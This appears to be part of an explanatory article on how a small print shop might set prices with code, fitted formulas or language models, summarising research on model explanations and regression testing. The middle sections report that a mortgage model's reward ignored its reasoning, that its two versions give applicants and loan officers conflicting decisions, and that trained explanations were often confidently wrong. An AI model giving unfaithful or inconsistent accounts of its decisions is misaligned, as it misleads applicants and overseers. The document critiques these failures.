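People who approve exceptions can also make prices worse. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a field experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries at a company whose staff could override an algorithm's prices. The researchers blocked some of the overrides that were forecast to do badly, and profits rose on average. The blocked overrides already looked poor, so the result doesn't show that overrides usually lose money. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of the research, notes that staff may also have information the algorithm lacks. The print shop could record how each exception turned out to see which kinds were worth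 making.

### A formula fitted to past prices

An owner with no fixed markup but years of old quotes could fit a linear regression to them, the same kind of model that priced the New York apartments. The result might look like this invented formula:

price = $20 + 1.24 × cost − $14 if the customer has ordered before

For the $350 job, it gives $20 + $434 − $14 = $440. The owner can see that the shop has been giving returning customers about $14 off, and can remove that discount to get $454.

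In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start when a lot depends on the decision. Her reason is that an explanation of an opaque model is in effect a second, simpler model, which must sometimes disagree with the first. If it never disagreed, the business could use the explanation to make the decisions and drop the original.

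Rudin argues that readable models are often about as accurate as less readable ones when the data consist of well-defined facts, contrary to the usual objection that they are less accurate. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) compared methods of predicting whether lenders would approve mortgages. Logistic regression, which is readable, was right 75.2% of the time, and gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, was right 88.1% of the time. This gap is probably weak evidence for the objection, because the logistic regression probably fitted the data badly. It predicted approval for nearly every application, and since lenders approved about 75% of them, it did no better than a rule of approving everyone.

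The best evidence on pricing comes from an aluminum retailer that sells to other businesses. In *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, Karlinsky Shichor (2018) used each salesperson's past quotes to build a linear model of that person's pricing. Each model estimated how much weight the salesperson gave to details such as material cost, order size and the customer's identity. Over eight working days and more than 2,000 quotes, the retailer's software showed salespeople their own model's price for a random selection of quotes, which they could adopt or ignore.

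The salespeople often ignored the model's suggestions, but gross profit was still $9.53 higher per line of a quote, a gain of up to 10%. The published version, *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, credits the suggestions with reducing biases that changed over time. In a simulation, letting the models set every price raised expected profit by 5.3% compared with the salespeople's prices, and leaving some quotes to the salespeople raised it by 6.8%. The simple linear model also did well against more complex methods. Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024) advises using the model for routine orders from regular customers and a person for complex orders and new customers.

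The test lasted only eight days at one company, and it measured profit, not whether anyone could explain a price. The linear models also weren't fully readable, because they included a separate adjustment for each customer. An owner could see that a customer's adjustment was −3%, but not why. The apartment experiments suggest that the print shop's owner should check the formula for mistakes before using it.

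### Training a model to explain its decisions

The mortgage researchers' main aim was a language model that decides accurately and explains itself well. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on American mortgage applications from 2024. Each application had 41 details, and the data excluded race, ethnicity and sex. The model had to write its reasoning first, then a short explanation, then its decision. The training had three stages:

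1. The model learned from 30,000 explanations and decisions by GPT-5, which got a second try when its decision was wrong.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of 15,000 new applications and earned 1 point when its decision matched the lender's.
3. The model wrote to applicants in 1,000 cases and earned points for politeness and for an eighth-grade reading level or easier.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. It compares each answer with the others for the same application:

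advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75, so each right answer scores +0.25 relative to the average and each wrong one −0.75. The model becomes more likely to write all of a right answer, including the explanation before the decision.

Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 84.5%, compared with 63.9% for GPT-5. Three loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and members of the public did so in 418 of 536.

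None of this tests faithfulness. For example, Cheng and colleagues never changed an applicant's income to check whether the decision changed as the explanation implied. Writing the explanation first doesn't guarantee that it shapes the decision. The reward depended only on the decision, so a right decision with the wrong reason received the full reward.

The third stage was supposed to change only the tone, but the reported accuracy figures imply that the applicant version's approval rate rose from about 75% to about 88%. The version for loan officers approved about 74% of applications, so the two versions must disagree on at least 13%. An applicant could receive a friendly approval while the loan officer reads a justification for refusing the same loan.

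Other researchers have directly trained models to explain their answers faithfully. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) added a word or someone's opinion to a question and checked whether the answer changed. For instance, a model might answer that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report to be helpful, but switch to saying Jordan wanted to take credit when the word "secretly" is added. They rewarded the model for mentioning the addition in its explanation when it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out when it hadn't.

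The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, where 1 is a perfect match. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, 0.664 would mean the explanation was right about whether an addition had influenced the model in 83% of cases. However, the researchers identified the influential additions before training and didn't update them as the model changed, so they can't say how much of the gain reflects better disclosure. Training on single words carried over only weakly to opinions in one model, and not at all in the other.

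*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model to state rules describing which requests it would refuse. A second model that read these rules predicted the refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. Another kind of training changed the model's behavior to fit its stated rules, and failures on a safety test fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. The print shop would care more about this second kind, because an accurate explanation of a $412 quote doesn't recover the $43.

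Free-form explanations of unusual behavior are harder to improve. Karvonen and colleagues found that their training made explanations more useful to weaker models trying to predict the explained model's behavior, but less useful to stronger ones. The trained explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

If a model trained this way attributed a $412 quote to the $415 email, the print shop's owner would still have to test that explanation by rerunning the quote.

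### Flexibility, skill and upkeep

| Design | What the shop gives up | Skill needed | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sets the price | Bargaining, and automatic quotes for jobs that don't fit the form | A developer or vendor for the setup; a calculator to check a quote | Change the form when products change |
| Approved rules | Discounts that nobody wrote down in advance | An owner who can state a policy exactly, and a developer | Review the rules when costs or policies change |
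| Limits and codes | Quick deals outside the limits | A developer; the owner sets the limits | Review code use and exceptions |
| Fitted formula | Any detail that isn't in the past data | Someone who understands regression | Refit when costs or markups change |
| Trained explanations | Little | Machine-learning specialists and thousands of past decisions | Retrain and retest with each new model |

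The print shop already has a markup rule, so its best choice is to have code set the price. If customers often bring rival offers, the owner can add an approved rule for matching them. Discount codes make sense only if bargaining wins enough work to pay for the extra checking. Training is out of reach for most small businesses, mainly because of the amount of data required. Cheng and colleagues used 46,000 applications, though the computing took only about 38 hours on two graphics cards.

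### Versions, test quotes and named approvers

Even when code sets the price, a model still reads the order, so the shop should use a dated model version and switch only on purpose. After any change to the model, the prompt, the price list or the code, it should rerun a set of test orders with known answers. Programmers call this a regression test, which has nothing to do with linear regression. With code setting the price, the print shop's set might include:

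- the 2,000 flyers, which should cost $455
- the same order with the rival's $415 in an email, which should still cost $455
- 4,000 flyers, which should cost $806
- an order with no quantity, which should produce a question
- a job that isn't on the price list, which should go to an employee

One run per order is enough to test the code, but checking that the model reads the order correctly takes many. If the model misreads a message one time in 20, 20 runs have only a 64% chance of showing the error. The owner should add every real mistake to the test set and rerun the set every few months, because even a model version with a fixed date can start giving different answers.

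Each exception also needs a named person who approves it. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (Sachan, Miller and Nguyen, 2025) proposes sending a model's uncertain cases to an expert. The system stores the prompt, the response, the model's name, the expert's identity and the final decision, and puts a digital fingerprint of the record on a blockchain to expose later changes. A print shop could get most of the benefit without a blockchain by adding two columns to a log that the assistant can't edit, one for the approver's name and one for the reason. If an employee lets a $412 quote through to keep a regular customer, the owner knows whom to ask.
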